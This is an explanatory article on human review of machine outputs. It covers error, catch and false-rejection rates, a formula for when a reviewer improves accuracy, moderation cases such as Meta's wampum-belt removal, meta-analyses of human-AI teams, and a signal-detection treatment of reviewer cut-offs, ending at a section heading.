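# Human review of machine outputs: designing oversight in which a person accepts or rejects

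## What the reviewer does and how each decision is scored

In human review of machine outputs, a machine produces an answer and a person, the reviewer, accepts or rejects it (some works say overseer or verifier). The answer might be a label on a photograph, a reading of a head scan or a number copied out of a clinical study. Lawmakers rely on this kind of arrangement. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires natural persons to oversee high-risk AI systems, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for human oversight written partly in response. The paper also warns that oversight fails easily. Reviewers overlook wrong outputs and sometimes add their own errors and biases.

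In August 2021 an Indigenous North American artist posted a picture on Facebook of a wampum belt, a traditional work of shells woven into images. The belt, titled "Kill the Indian/ Save the Man", dealt with the discovery that May of unmarked graves at a former residential school for Indigenous children in Kamloops, British Columbia. The next day the automated systems of Meta, Facebook's parent company, flagged the post as possible hate speech. A human reviewer agreed and removed it. The artist appealed, and a second reviewer upheld the removal. After the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's moderation decisions, took up the case, Meta conceded an "enforcement error". The first words of the title could pass for hate speech in isolation, but the caption made it plain that the artist was condemning the phrase. Meta could give no specific reason why both reviewers had made the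 same mistake.

In the simplest case, a machine labels a message and a person accepts or rejects the label.

### The reviewer as a policy

Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024), in *AI, Meet Human*, a survey of systems that combine human and machine decisions, use content moderation as their running example. They define the reviewer's part as a policy, meaning a rule that takes in certain things and returns one of two answers:

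```
ρ : X × Y × Z × F → {accept, reject}
```

X is the input, here the picture and its caption. Y is the machine's output, the label "hate speech". Z is the reviewer's expertise, which may or may not overlap with the machine's. For the wampum belt, the useful part of Z was knowing what had happened at Kamloops three months earlier. F is the machine, or in practice what the reviewer knows about how it works and where it fails.

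Often the reviewer has no access to the machine, or takes no account of it, and the policy shrinks:

```
ρ : X × Y × Z → {accept, reject}
```

A reviewer in this position has to find every error from the case alone. Punzi and colleagues list what overseers commonly monitor, and most of it belongs to F. For instance, messages change over time, and a classifier trained on old ones starts to fail in consistent, predictable ways. A reviewer who knows about the change can check the new kind of message more closely. Overall accuracy can stay high despite these failures, because the change may affect only a small share of messages. Ordinary classifiers also label every case, including those unlike any in their training data, so the label alone doesn't show whether the case was easy or hopeless for the classifier.

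Knowing the machine can also lead reviewers to reject good outputs, because people who see a machine fail tend to doubt it more with each mistake and reject more of what it produces. So F helps most when it shows the reviewer where the machine fails, while a general impression that the machine fails may do harm.

Writing the reviewer as a function implies that the same inputs always get the same answer, but human reviewers often disagree with each other about the right answer. Any rate that describes "the reviewer" is therefore an average over many cases, and usually over several people.

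### Four results and the rates built on them

An output is right or wrong, and the reviewer accepts or rejects it. That gives four results. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 messages and gets 100 of them wrong (the numbers are invented, for illustration):

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | 855: a right answer stands | 45: a right answer goes out |
| Output is wrong | 30: an error gets through | 70: the reviewer catches an error |

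The machine error rate, p, is the share of outputs that are wrong before review, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The catch rate, h, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, here 70%. The false rejection rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects, here 45 in 900, or 5%.

h and f are hard to compare directly because they have different denominators. In the table, the reviewer rejects 70% of the wrong labels and only 5% of the correct ones, yet 45 of the 115 rejections, about two in five, are mistakes. If the machine improved until only 1% of its labels were wrong, and h and f stayed the same, about seven in eight rejections would be mistakes.

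"Right" and "wrong" describe the machine's output, not whether the message is offensive. The Oversight Board's *Stop "Algospeak" Including Emojis Used for Hate Speech* concerns two posts from May 2025 that used monkey emojis to refer to Black people. Meta's classifiers identified the content but took no action, and after users appealed, human reviewers left both posts up. Meta later decided that this was wrong and removed them. These posts belong in the same cell of the table as the wampum belt post, because in all three cases the machine was wrong and the reviewer let its answer stand. It doesn't matter that the wampum belt post was innocent and came down, while these two were hateful and stayed up. People who work in moderation often speak of false positives and false negatives, and it is useful to ask whether they mean the classifier's mistakes about messages or the reviewer's mistakes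 about the classifier.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, calls accepting a wrong output over-reliance and rejecting a correct one under-reliance. The over-reliance rate is therefore 1 − h, or 30% in the example, and the under-reliance rate is f.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a narrower definition of over-reliance, counting only cases where a person had the right answer first, received wrong advice and switched. It excludes cases where the person and the machine made the same mistake from the start, because these don't show whether the advice had any influence. The narrow measure requires the person to record an answer before seeing the machine's, which an ordinary review step doesn't include. A log of acceptances and rejections, once someone has established which outputs were right, supports only the wide measure,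 which combines errors the reviewer would have avoided alone with errors the reviewer would have made anyway.

Studies can use conflicting terms for the same outcome. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares several sets of terms for each combination of first answer, machine answer and final answer. A person who starts out wrong and then accepts correct advice shows "appropriate reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. Over-reliance figures from two studies may therefore not be comparable if the studies define the term differently.

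### What follows a rejection

When a reviewer rejects an answer, something usually has to replace it. In Punzi and colleagues' scheme, the reviewer supplies their own answer. An organisation can also pass the case to a second person or have the machine try again, perhaps with a note on what was wrong. Gaube and colleagues add some interventions that don't supply a replacement. A reviewer may halt the process or flag the case, and developers may retrain the system, which helps later cases but not the present one.

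The repair rate, r, is the share of rightly rejected outputs whose replacement is correct. The damage rate, s, is the share of wrongly rejected outputs whose replacement is wrong. If r is 80% and s is 20% in the example above, 56 of the 70 errors caught are corrected and 14 are replaced with a different error. Of the 45 good outputs rejected, 9 are replaced with errors and 36 with correct outputs, so the work on those 36 was unnecessary.

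When there are only two possible labels and a rejection flips the label, both rates are 100%. If "hate speech" is wrong then "not hate speech" is right, so every justified rejection corrects an error and every unjustified one introduces an error. Both rates can be lower for longer outputs. A reviewer who rightly rejects a summary over a wrong date may write a new one with a wrong name in it. A reviewer who wrongly rejects a sound summary will often write another sound one, which wastes an hour but adds no error. Whether review raises accuracy depends on all five rates together, so a high catch rate alone is weak evidence that it does.

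Sending rejected cases to a second person can lower s even with two labels, if that person can restore the machine's answer. But the second opinion isn't necessarily independent of the first. The two moderators who saw the wampum belt made the same error, and the Oversight Board asked Meta to study whether reviewers become more or less accurate when they know that someone has contested the first decision. Designing the review therefore includes deciding what the second person is told about the first decision.

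### Arrangements that resemble review

In decision support, a person has a case to decide and a machine offers advice, as when a radiologist reads a scan with software that highlights suspect regions. Most of the terms for describing reliance come from studies of this arrangement, so applying their findings to accept-or-reject review requires some care.

A machine can also leave a person the cases it is likely to get wrong, which Punzi and colleagues call learning to abstain. Either the machine or the person answers each case, so the person has no output to check. In this literature, a "reject option" means that the machine can reject a case. Designers can combine abstention with human review, for example by using the machine's confidence to select outputs for review.

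Reviewing also differs from monitoring a running system, as an operator in a power plant does. The system keeps running unless the operator stops it, whereas a reviewer has to give a verdict on each output.

### Checking against a target, and judging without one

The table can be used only if someone can say which outputs are wrong. In *Distinguishing Verification from Judgment in Human-in-the-Loop Evidence Synthesis*, Frederickson argues that people who put a "human in the loop" often skip this step when pooling results from many medical studies. Verification means checking an output against a target fixed beforehand, such as whether the machine copied a figure correctly or whether a study meets the stated criterion for inclusion. Judgement means choosing the target. For example, whether to keep a borderline study depends on whether missing a relevant study is worse, for this purpose, than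 including an irrelevant one, and whether two groups of patients are similar enough to compare depends on the comparison. Adding a reviewer does not settle such questions unless someone makes the decision rule and the trade-off explicit.

Frederickson's analysis is conceptual, with no experiment, but its point is hard to dispute because p, h and f have no values without a target. Two reviewers who disagree may each be applying a sensible rule, and a count of their "errors" would only reflect which rule the person counting prefers.

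*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors to detect. It distinguishes how well a person can tell errors from correct outputs and how readily they report them. This is straightforward for inaccuracy, but for unfairness someone must first choose a standard, since an output can satisfy one standard of fairness and violate another.

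Content moderation falls somewhere in between. Platforms have written rules, but they revise them often and leave much open to interpretation. Facebook had a policy that covered the wampum case, which allowed users to quote hateful language to condemn it if their intent was clear. Moderators had to judge whether it was clear, and Meta's guidance expected them to infer intent from the content and not rely solely on an explicit statement. To score reviewers on cases like this, an organisation has to decide in advance whose reading counts as the right answer. In the wampum case, that reading came from Meta, which reconsidered its decision after the Board had selected the case, and the Board then confirmed it.

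### Levels of automation and Bainbridge's ironies

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remote-controlled underwater vehicles and proposed what became known as levels of automation. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular idea that a system either is automated or is not. The short version that later writers copied has ten levels, from level 1, where the person does everything, to level 10, where the computer acts and ignores the person. Accept-or-reject review is level 5, where the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, the human has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. If the reviewer does nothing, which may be most of the time for someone tired or overloaded, the computer carries out its suggestion at level 6 but not at level 5.

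Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, returned to the original three-page table and found details that the short list omits. The table's title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", and the table treated selecting, approving, starting and reporting on an action as separate functions. A designer can therefore have a person approve the action while the machine does the rest.

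Johnson and colleagues doubt that the levels form an ordered scale. A machine that only fetches the options has considerable power if the person has no other way of learning what they are, even though its role seems modest. A classifier has the same power over a moderator who sees only the posts it flags. Johnson and colleagues also complain that the levels give designers too little guidance. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* replies that the 1978 work was never meant to give any. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

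*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), published five years after the levels, made the most influential case against leaving a person to check a machine. It drew on chemical plants and flight decks. It argues that designers regard the operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can, which leaves the operator with the tasks they could not automate and the duty of watching the automation. After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can no longer keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not fix this, since they can write down numbers without noticing what the numbers are. Skills also fade without use, so an operator who has only been watching is out of practice when the process goes wrong and calls for more skill than usual.

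Bainbridge calls checking a computer's decisions "an impossible task" for the operator. The company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator. It decides faster than the operator can follow and weighs more factors, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough for the task in the first place, it is unclear on what grounds the operator should overrule the machine. Systems that rarely need a person may also need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

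Some of this applies only loosely to the reviewer. Ruling on every output is more active than watching a dial that rarely moves, although a reviewer who accepts ninety-nine outputs in a hundred is in a similar position. The impossible-task argument applies more directly, but it is incomplete because it assumes that the person knows nothing useful that the machine lacks. For example, a moderator who remembers the news from Kamloops can correct a classifier that is better on average.

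Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that Meta has been cutting human moderators in favour of AI systems. In Meta's latest tests, these systems made on average 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content, and found 10 percent more actual violations. Meta employees told *The Guardian* that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and often take down posts they should leave alone. Both accounts can be true, because the systems can do better on average while people still do better on a minority of posts. A reviewer can be useful on those posts if someone knows which ones they are.

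## Deciding whether a reviewer will improve the results

A reviewer changes the results only by rejecting outputs, since accepted outputs stay unchanged. To find out what a reviewer adds, it is therefore enough to count the rejected outputs that go from wrong to right and those that go from right to wrong.

### The change in accuracy

The five rates defined earlier give both counts as shares of all outputs. Errors that the reviewer catches and repairs make up p·h·r, and correct outputs that the reviewer rejects and replaces with wrong ones make up (1 − p)·f·s. The difference is what review does to accuracy:

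```
change in accuracy = p·h·r − (1 − p)·f·s
```

All other rejections take time but leave accuracy where it was.

*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) applies the same accounting to overriding the majority answer of several AI votes. It calls the two groups rescues and regressions, and the change in accuracy is rescues minus regressions, divided by the number of cases. This version is useful for a review step that already exists, because it doesn't require p or h, only the right answers for the outputs the reviewer rejected. The separate rates are useful for forecasting, such as estimating the effect of a better machine.

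Take a reviewer who catches 60% of errors (h = 0.60), wrongly rejects 5% of correct outputs (f = 0.05), repairs 80% of the errors they catch (r = 0.8) and spoils half of the correct outputs they reject (s = 0.5). Here is what happens to 1,000 outputs from two machines:

| | Machine error rate 10% | Machine error rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs before review | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 60 | 12 |
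| Errors corrected | 48 | 9.6 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 45 | 49 |
| Errors introduced | 22.5 | 24.5 |
| Net change in correct outputs | +25.5 | −14.9 |

The reviewer raises the first machine's accuracy from 90% to 92.55%, a gain of 2.55 percentage points, but lowers the second's from 98% to 96.51%, a loss of 1.49 points. The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns, but the second machine's outputs include fewer errors to find and slightly more correct outputs to spoil.

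Setting the change to zero gives the machine error rate at which the reviewer makes no difference:

```
break-even p = f·s / (h·r + f·s)
```

For this reviewer it is 0.025 / 0.505, or just under 5%. Below that, review lowers accuracy.

At a 2% error rate, training the reviewer to catch more errors isn't enough, because even a reviewer who caught every error would make the results 0.85 points worse if the other rates stayed the same. Cutting the false rejection rate from 5% to just under 2% would bring the reviewer to break-even. When the machine is good, most of the harm a reviewer can do comes from rejecting correct outputs, because there are so many of them.

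Real reviewers can be worse than the one in the example. *EduPanel* (2026) had experts check the outputs of an AI system that judges teaching videos, including some planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. If disagreement counts as rejection, and r and s are as above, the break-even error rate is about 12%. That may be generous, since the experts often recognised a problem without changing their own ratings.

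At the other extreme, a machine can be so bad that nearly any reviewer helps. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, describe a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to accuse people of fraud. A later audit found that 93% of its fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't reliably measure the reviewers' effect. Even if review accounted for the whole improvement, the reviewed process was still too inaccurate to use.

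The formula treats h, f, r and s as fixed, but a new machine will probably change them. The errors that remain after an upgrade may be harder to notice and repair. A reviewer who rarely sees an error may also start to reject fewer outputs, whether correct or incorrect, which lowers both h and f. The break-even point is therefore a rough guide to when to reassess a review step, and rates measured on the old machine are not enough to decide whether to keep it.

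### When the answer is yes or no

If the machine gives one of two answers and a rejection flips it, r and s are both 1 and the formula becomes:

```
change in accuracy = p·h − (1 − p)·f
```

The break-even error rate is f / (h + f). With h = 0.60 and f = 0.05, this is 7.7%, which is higher than before because every false rejection now introduces an error. The reviewer adds 1.5 points at a 10% error rate and takes away 3.7 points at 2%.

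In this case, review raises accuracy exactly when more than half of the reviewer's rejections are justified. That is true at the 10% error rate, where 60 of 105 rejections are justified, but not at 2%, where only 12 of 61 are.

Suppose the reviewer can't tell wrong outputs from correct ones at all, so that h equals f. If the machine is right more than half the time, most of this reviewer's rejections are mistakes, and each one lowers accuracy on average. If the reviewer instead decides every case alone and rejects whenever the machine disagrees, the final answers are the reviewer's own, and they are as accurate as they would have been without the machine. A reviewer who is less accurate than the machine can still improve the results, but only by overruling it selectively, in cases where the reviewer is more likely to be right.

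### When errors have different costs

Accuracy counts every error equally. If correcting an error saves an amount G, and introducing one costs an amount L, the value of review per output is:

```
value of review = p·h·r·G − (1 − p)·f·s·L
```

The break-even error rate becomes f·s·L / (h·r·G + f·s·L).

A reviewer with the same rates for two labels may improve the results for one and worsen them for the other. Suppose a machine labels scans "cancer" or "no cancer", and missing a cancer is ten times as bad as sending a healthy person for more tests. Rightly rejecting a "no cancer" label prevents a missed cancer, and wrongly rejecting one causes unnecessary tests, so G is ten times L. With h = 0.60 and f = 0.05, review improves the results if more than about 0.8% of the "no cancer" labels are wrong. For the "cancer" labels, a right rejection prevents unnecessary tests and a wrong one causes a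 missed cancer, so L is ten times G. Review then improves the results only if more than about 45% of those labels are wrong.

Review also takes time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) includes a worked case in which looking up one fact takes 3 minutes and an error that escapes wastes 10 hours. Checking every line of a draft takes 27 minutes, so it saves time overall when the error rate is above 27/600, or 4.5%. The reviewer in that test was an AI model that caught every error wherever it checked. With a person who caught 60% of errors and repaired 80% of those, the error rate would have to be above roughly 9% to justify the same 27 minutes, before counting any errors the person introduced.

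### What the experiments found

The formula shows that a reviewer can make the results worse. Hundreds of experiments bear on whether reviewers usually do.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They looked for augmentation, where the combination beats the person alone, and synergy, where it beats both the person alone and the AI alone.

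They expressed the results as Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary, with a correction for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers pool results from experiments with different scales. It also means g is not a change in percentage points, so it can't go into the formula above.

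For augmentation, g was 0.64, so people did considerably better with AI than without it. For synergy, g was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so on average an organisation would have got better results from the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, than from the two together.

Studies often report only augmentation, which is how much the machine improves a person's results. Someone deciding whether to add a reviewer needs to compare the reviewed results with those of the machine alone, because augmentation can be large even when the reviewer makes the machine's results worse.

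The average also combined two opposite results. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). The second result is the closest the data come to a direct test of adding a person to a machine that is already better. It fits the arithmetic, since a better machine leaves fewer errors to correct.

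#### Hotel reviews and birds

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the contrast with two tasks from one experiment:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The suggested explanation is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. For example, people who could barely tell fake reviews from real ones had no good basis for overruling an AI that could tell them apart.

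The original experiment, reported in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), complicates this a little. Each participant judged 30 items with a simulated AI that they were told was 90% accurate. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items but on only three of ten items from two groups where the researchers had made it weak, such as hotel reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Some participants saw only the AI's answers. Others also saw a note on each item from a weak group, giving the AI's accuracy on items of that type.

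In the bird task, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone only when they saw these notes. The 69% and 90% in the table appear to come from that condition too, judging by Cabrera and colleagues' confidence intervals. Without the notes, participants did worse than people who had no AI on two similar kinds of woodpecker, one of the groups where the AI was weak. So participants needed both skill at the task and information about where the AI fails to reach 90%.

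In the hotel task, participants got the same kind of information and made little use of it. The AI's verdict was either fake or real, so a participant told that it was right on only 20% of a certain type of review could reverse it every time. Reversing the verdict on both groups where the AI was weak, and accepting it everywhere else, would have given 26 correct answers out of 30, or 87%, with no skill at spotting fakes. Participants scored only 69%. Each condition had only about 25 people, all crowdworkers, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the pattern.

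#### The update on generative AI

Most of the AI in the 2024 analysis was not generative. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the original (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data, and the analysis updates automatically as new papers appear.

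The October run covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. Augmentation was 0.53. Only 171 of the results, from 54 experiments, included a measurement of the AI working alone, and for those synergy was −0.35 (confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Removing eight outlying experiments reduced the loss to −0.20. The results for generative AI thus match the earlier pattern, in which people do better with the machine than without it, but the combination does worse than the better of the two alone.

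Few experiments measured the AI alone, so more than nine in ten of the results can't show whether the person helped.

Medicine has the same gap. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of cases correctly unaided and 82.6% with a language model. But when their own answer was right and the model's advice was wrong, they kept their answer only 64.6% of the time. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that did include an AI-alone comparison. Physicians made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, but physicians working with AI were not clearly better than the AI alone.

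#### Judging who is lying

Lie detection is a useful test case because earlier research has found that laypeople do about as well as chance. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, gave 373 people short written accounts of events such as a car accident or an operation, some of them partly invented. Each account came with a verdict from a fictitious AI lie detector. The verdicts were right 89% of the time for roughly half the participants and 54% of the time for the rest, and the researchers told participants which rate applied to them.

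With the better detector, participants scored 0.76, while the detector alone scored 0.90. These figures are areas under the ROC curve, although the paper's discussion calls them accuracy. They give the chance that a randomly chosen true account gets a higher truthfulness rating than a randomly chosen false one, and guessing gives 0.5. The loss is large, and participants could have avoided it by copying the detector's answers. They resisted those answers most when it predicted with high confidence that someone was lying.

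The weaker detector scored 0.54 alone and 0.57 with people, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A poor machine leaves many errors to correct, but a reviewer can help only if they can recognise those errors.

Participants earned nothing extra for being right, and nobody suffered if they were wrong, so people with more at stake might have taken the detector more seriously. But Loconte and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which accuracy fell from 69% for the lie detector alone to chance level when people could overrule it.

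#### How far this applies to accept-or-reject review

Results varied widely around these averages. I², which estimates how much of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than sampling error, was 97.7% for synergy in the 2024 analysis and 93.8% in the 2026 update. Tasks, people and machines differed so much that the pooled figure can't predict how well a particular review step will work. The 2026 update also combines measures such as speed, accuracy and creative quality, and people checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

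The comparison is also slightly unfair to the combination, because synergy is measured against the better of two observed averages, and luck partly determines which one looks better.

Few of these experiments tested pure accept-or-reject review. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. This is decision support, in which the person has to produce an answer anyway. An accept-or-reject reviewer starts from an output that will stand unless they object, and objecting is often more work than accepting. This difference may well lower both the catch rate and the false rejection rate, so it could make the losses smaller or larger.

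*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) comes closer to a real review step. A Google system interviewed actors playing patients in 60 scenarios, then drafted a medical note with a diagnosis and a message to the patient. Experienced physicians edited the drafts and decided whether to send the message. Other physicians rated the notes before and after editing. The editing physicians also reviewed notes written by less experienced physicians and by nurse practitioners and physician assistants, without knowing who or what had written each one.

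Edits to the AI's notes improved the diagnosis in four of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. Edits to the notes written by people improved the diagnosis in about one scenario in five or six. The AI's drafts were better to begin with, so there was less to gain. The physicians didn't know which notes were the AI's, so a dislike of machines can't explain the difference.

An organisation might still want physicians to review the AI's work because, in the same study, reviewing took about 40% less of their time than conducting a full text consultation themselves. But their edits made the AI's diagnoses worse more often than better.

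### Reasons that don't depend on average accuracy

Supporters of human review can accept all of this and still want a reviewer. Crootof and colleagues list nine purposes for which lawmakers might put a person in the process, and point out that several have nothing to do with accuracy. But each purpose has its own requirements, and if the reviewer doesn't meet them, the organisation spends time and money on review without getting the benefit.

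#### Rare, severe errors

The 2024 analysis argues that even if an AI is more accurate on average, it may be worth including people who reduce the number of rare but very serious mistakes.

The machine in the earlier example gets 20 outputs in 1,000 wrong. If one of those errors is a disaster, 100 times as harmful as an ordinary error, a reviewer with the same catch and repair rates prevents about 57 units of harm, 48 of them from the disaster. The reviewer's own ordinary mistakes add 24.5 units, so review is worthwhile even though it still lowers accuracy.

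This argument holds only if the reviewer catches at least about a fifth of the disastrous errors and doesn't introduce new ones. The overall catch rate can't show whether the reviewer catches enough of them, because it mostly reflects ordinary errors. If the reviewer's own mistakes were disastrous as often as the machine's, they would add about 146 units of harm, and the argument for review would fail. A designer who relies on it therefore needs a reviewer who can recognize disastrous errors, and needs evidence about those errors in particular, which is hard to collect because they are rare.

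#### Contested values

When people disagree about the right answer, the accuracy formula can't show whether a reviewer helps, because measuring accuracy requires an agreed answer to check outputs against.

A human reviewer can fit the decision to the case and give reasons that the people affected can understand and challenge. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a system that estimates a treatment's risk on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. A physician who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions can adjust the estimate. The reviewer needs information about the case that the machine lacks, and permission to depart from the general rule. They also need to understand why the machine gave its answer, because otherwise, as Crootof and colleagues put it, the explanation is little more than a rationalisation after the fact.

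If reviewers adjust every case to its circumstances, the organisation loses the consistency that was one of the reasons for using a machine.

#### Someone who answers for the decision

People often want a person to be responsible for important decisions. Crootof and colleagues say that someone can legitimately bear that responsibility if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. A person without these may still get the blame. Crootof and colleagues use the term "liability sponge" for someone who bears the legal and moral consequences of a failure they could not have prevented.

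*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) has a similar list. An overseer is effective only if they can change the outcome, understand the situation, have control over their own actions and intend to do the job properly. The last condition is easy to overlook, but a reviewer who meets only the other three will not reduce any risk.

A design that makes reviewers more accurate can also make them feel less responsible. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone. When the drone got into trouble, participants saw six possible actions, and an AI left six, four, two or one of them available. Participants could also reject every action. Those with one available action made better decisions than the others, which is unsurprising, because the AI always left the correct action available when there was one. They also felt less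 responsible when the drone crashed. Participants with two, four or six available actions felt about equally responsible, and their accuracy did not differ significantly either.

The one-action condition is very close to accept-or-reject review. Participants could approve or refuse the machine's proposal but had no alternative to offer, and few refused. Faas and colleagues conclude that people felt morally responsible only when they had a meaningful choice. The study measured feelings in a simulation, not whether anyone was actually responsible. But the finding suggests that an organisation that wants an accountable reviewer has to provide another way to reach a decision after a rejection, such as letting the reviewer give their own answer or pass the case to a colleague who can decide.

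#### Purposes that need little judgement

A few of the purposes on Crootof and colleagues' list need very little from the reviewer. Requiring a person to approve individual trades would slow down high-frequency trading even if that person approved every trade. A rule meant to protect jobs works as long as someone has the job. These aims can be legitimate, but achieving them doesn't show that the reviewer makes decisions safer. Crootof and colleagues warn that protecting doctors' jobs doesn't benefit patients if those doctors injure more of them.

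Whatever the purpose of the review, the accuracy formula still shows its effect on errors. At a 2% machine error rate, the reviewer in the first example adds about 15 wrong results in every 1,000. An organisation may accept these extra errors to have someone answer for its decisions, but it should know the number when it decides.

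## Why reviewers miss errors and reject correct outputs

The reviewer in the earlier example catches 60% of wrong outputs and rejects 5% of correct ones. These rates tend to rise and fall together, so telling the reviewer to be stricter will probably raise both. A low catch rate can mean that the reviewer can't tell wrong outputs from correct ones, or that they can but reject only when they are very sure. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint or hidden things, separates these two explanations using only h and f.

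### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose every output gives the reviewer some impression of how likely it is to be wrong, and these impressions fall on a single scale of "sign of error". A summary with a date in the wrong century is high on the scale. Wrong outputs are higher on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap because some correct outputs look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The standard version of the theory assumes that each group forms a bell curve with the same spread. The reviewer sets a cut-off on the scale and rejects every output above it.

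The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs above the cut-off, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs above it. Lowering the cut-off raises both rates.

Sensitivity, written d' ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. When d' is zero, the curves coincide and the reviewer is guessing. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off, measured from the midpoint between the two centres. When c is zero, the reviewer accepts wrong outputs at the same rate as they reject correct ones. As c rises, the reviewer rejects fewer outputs, both wrong and correct.

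```
d' = z(h) − z(f)
c  = −[z(h) + z(f)] / 2
```

Here z(x) is the value below which a share x of a standard normal distribution lies (NORM.S.INV in a spreadsheet). For the example reviewer, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.05) is −1.64, so d' = 1.90 and c = 0.70.

### The best cut-off when errors are rare

Consider an output that lies exactly on the cut-off. If it is wrong, rejecting it corrects an error with probability r. If it is correct, rejecting it introduces an error with probability s. At the best cut-off these two effects balance:

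```
p · r · (height of wrong-output curve) = (1 − p) · s · (height of correct-output curve)
```

For two bell curves with the same spread, the first height divided by the second is e^(d'·c). Solving for c gives

```
best c = ln[(1 − p)·s / (p·r)] / d'
```

With p = 2%, r = 0.8 and s = 0.5, the fraction inside the logarithm is about 31. The reviewer should reject only when the sign of error is at least 31 times as common among wrong outputs as among correct ones. That puts the best c at 1.80, far above the reviewer's 0.70. The table shows how three cut-offs perform at two machine error rates, with d' fixed at 1.90:

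| | Reviewer's own cut-off | Best cut-off for p = 10% | Best cut-off for p = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion (c) | 0.70 | 0.91 | 1.80 |
| Catch rate (h) | 60% | 52% | 20% |
| False rejection rate (f) | 5% | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| Change in accuracy at p = 10% | +2.55 points | +2.71 points | +1.44 points |
| Change in accuracy at p = 2% | −1.49 points | −0.72 points | +0.17 points |

At a 2% error rate, this reviewer's best cut-off catches about 20% of the errors and raises accuracy by 0.17 points. In 1,000 outputs, the reviewer would catch about 4 of the 20 errors and reject about 3 correct outputs. Any stricter cut-off would lower accuracy, so an auditor who saw the 16 missed errors might wrongly conclude that the reviewer was careless.

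The conclusion changes if some errors matter more than others. If leaving an error in place does ten times as much harm as introducing one, the best cut-off at p = 2% catches 64% of errors and rejects about 6% of correct outputs. Reviewers can't choose the right cut-off unless someone tells them how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### How to catch more errors without rejecting more correct outputs

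One way to catch more errors without rejecting more correct outputs is to raise sensitivity, the reviewer's ability to tell the two apart. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models a reviewer who looks for one specified error and has a fixed limit on false alarms. In this model, sensitivity (d') is the size of the error multiplied by the square root of the precision of the evidence. Precision is the sum of baseline evidence, what a skilled person adds at each inspection step, and what an automated checker adds. Because of the square root, a given percentage increase in d' requires a larger percentage increase in precision. To catch 60% of errors while rejecting only 0.3% of correct outputs, the example reviewer would need a d' of about 3.0, which takes two and a half times as much evidence.

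The results in *EduPanel*, where experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos, fit this model well. The experts disagreed with 29% of planted errors of two points, 41% of those of three points and 55% of those of four. Given their 10% rate of disagreement with correct outputs, these figures correspond to a d' of about 0.73, 1.05 and 1.41, almost exactly in proportion to the size of the error. Three data points from one study don't prove the model, but they show how much a single catch rate depends on which errors it includes.

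The other way is to give the reviewer a set of outputs with a higher share of errors. Suppose a filter picks 100 of the 1,000 outputs, and 10 of those are wrong. With the best cut-off for a 10% error rate, the reviewer catches about 5 errors and rejects about 3 correct outputs. That is one more error than they would catch by reviewing all 1,000, with about the same number of false rejections and a tenth of the work. This assumes that the errors the filter picks are no harder to spot than the others.

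### Rare targets in visual search

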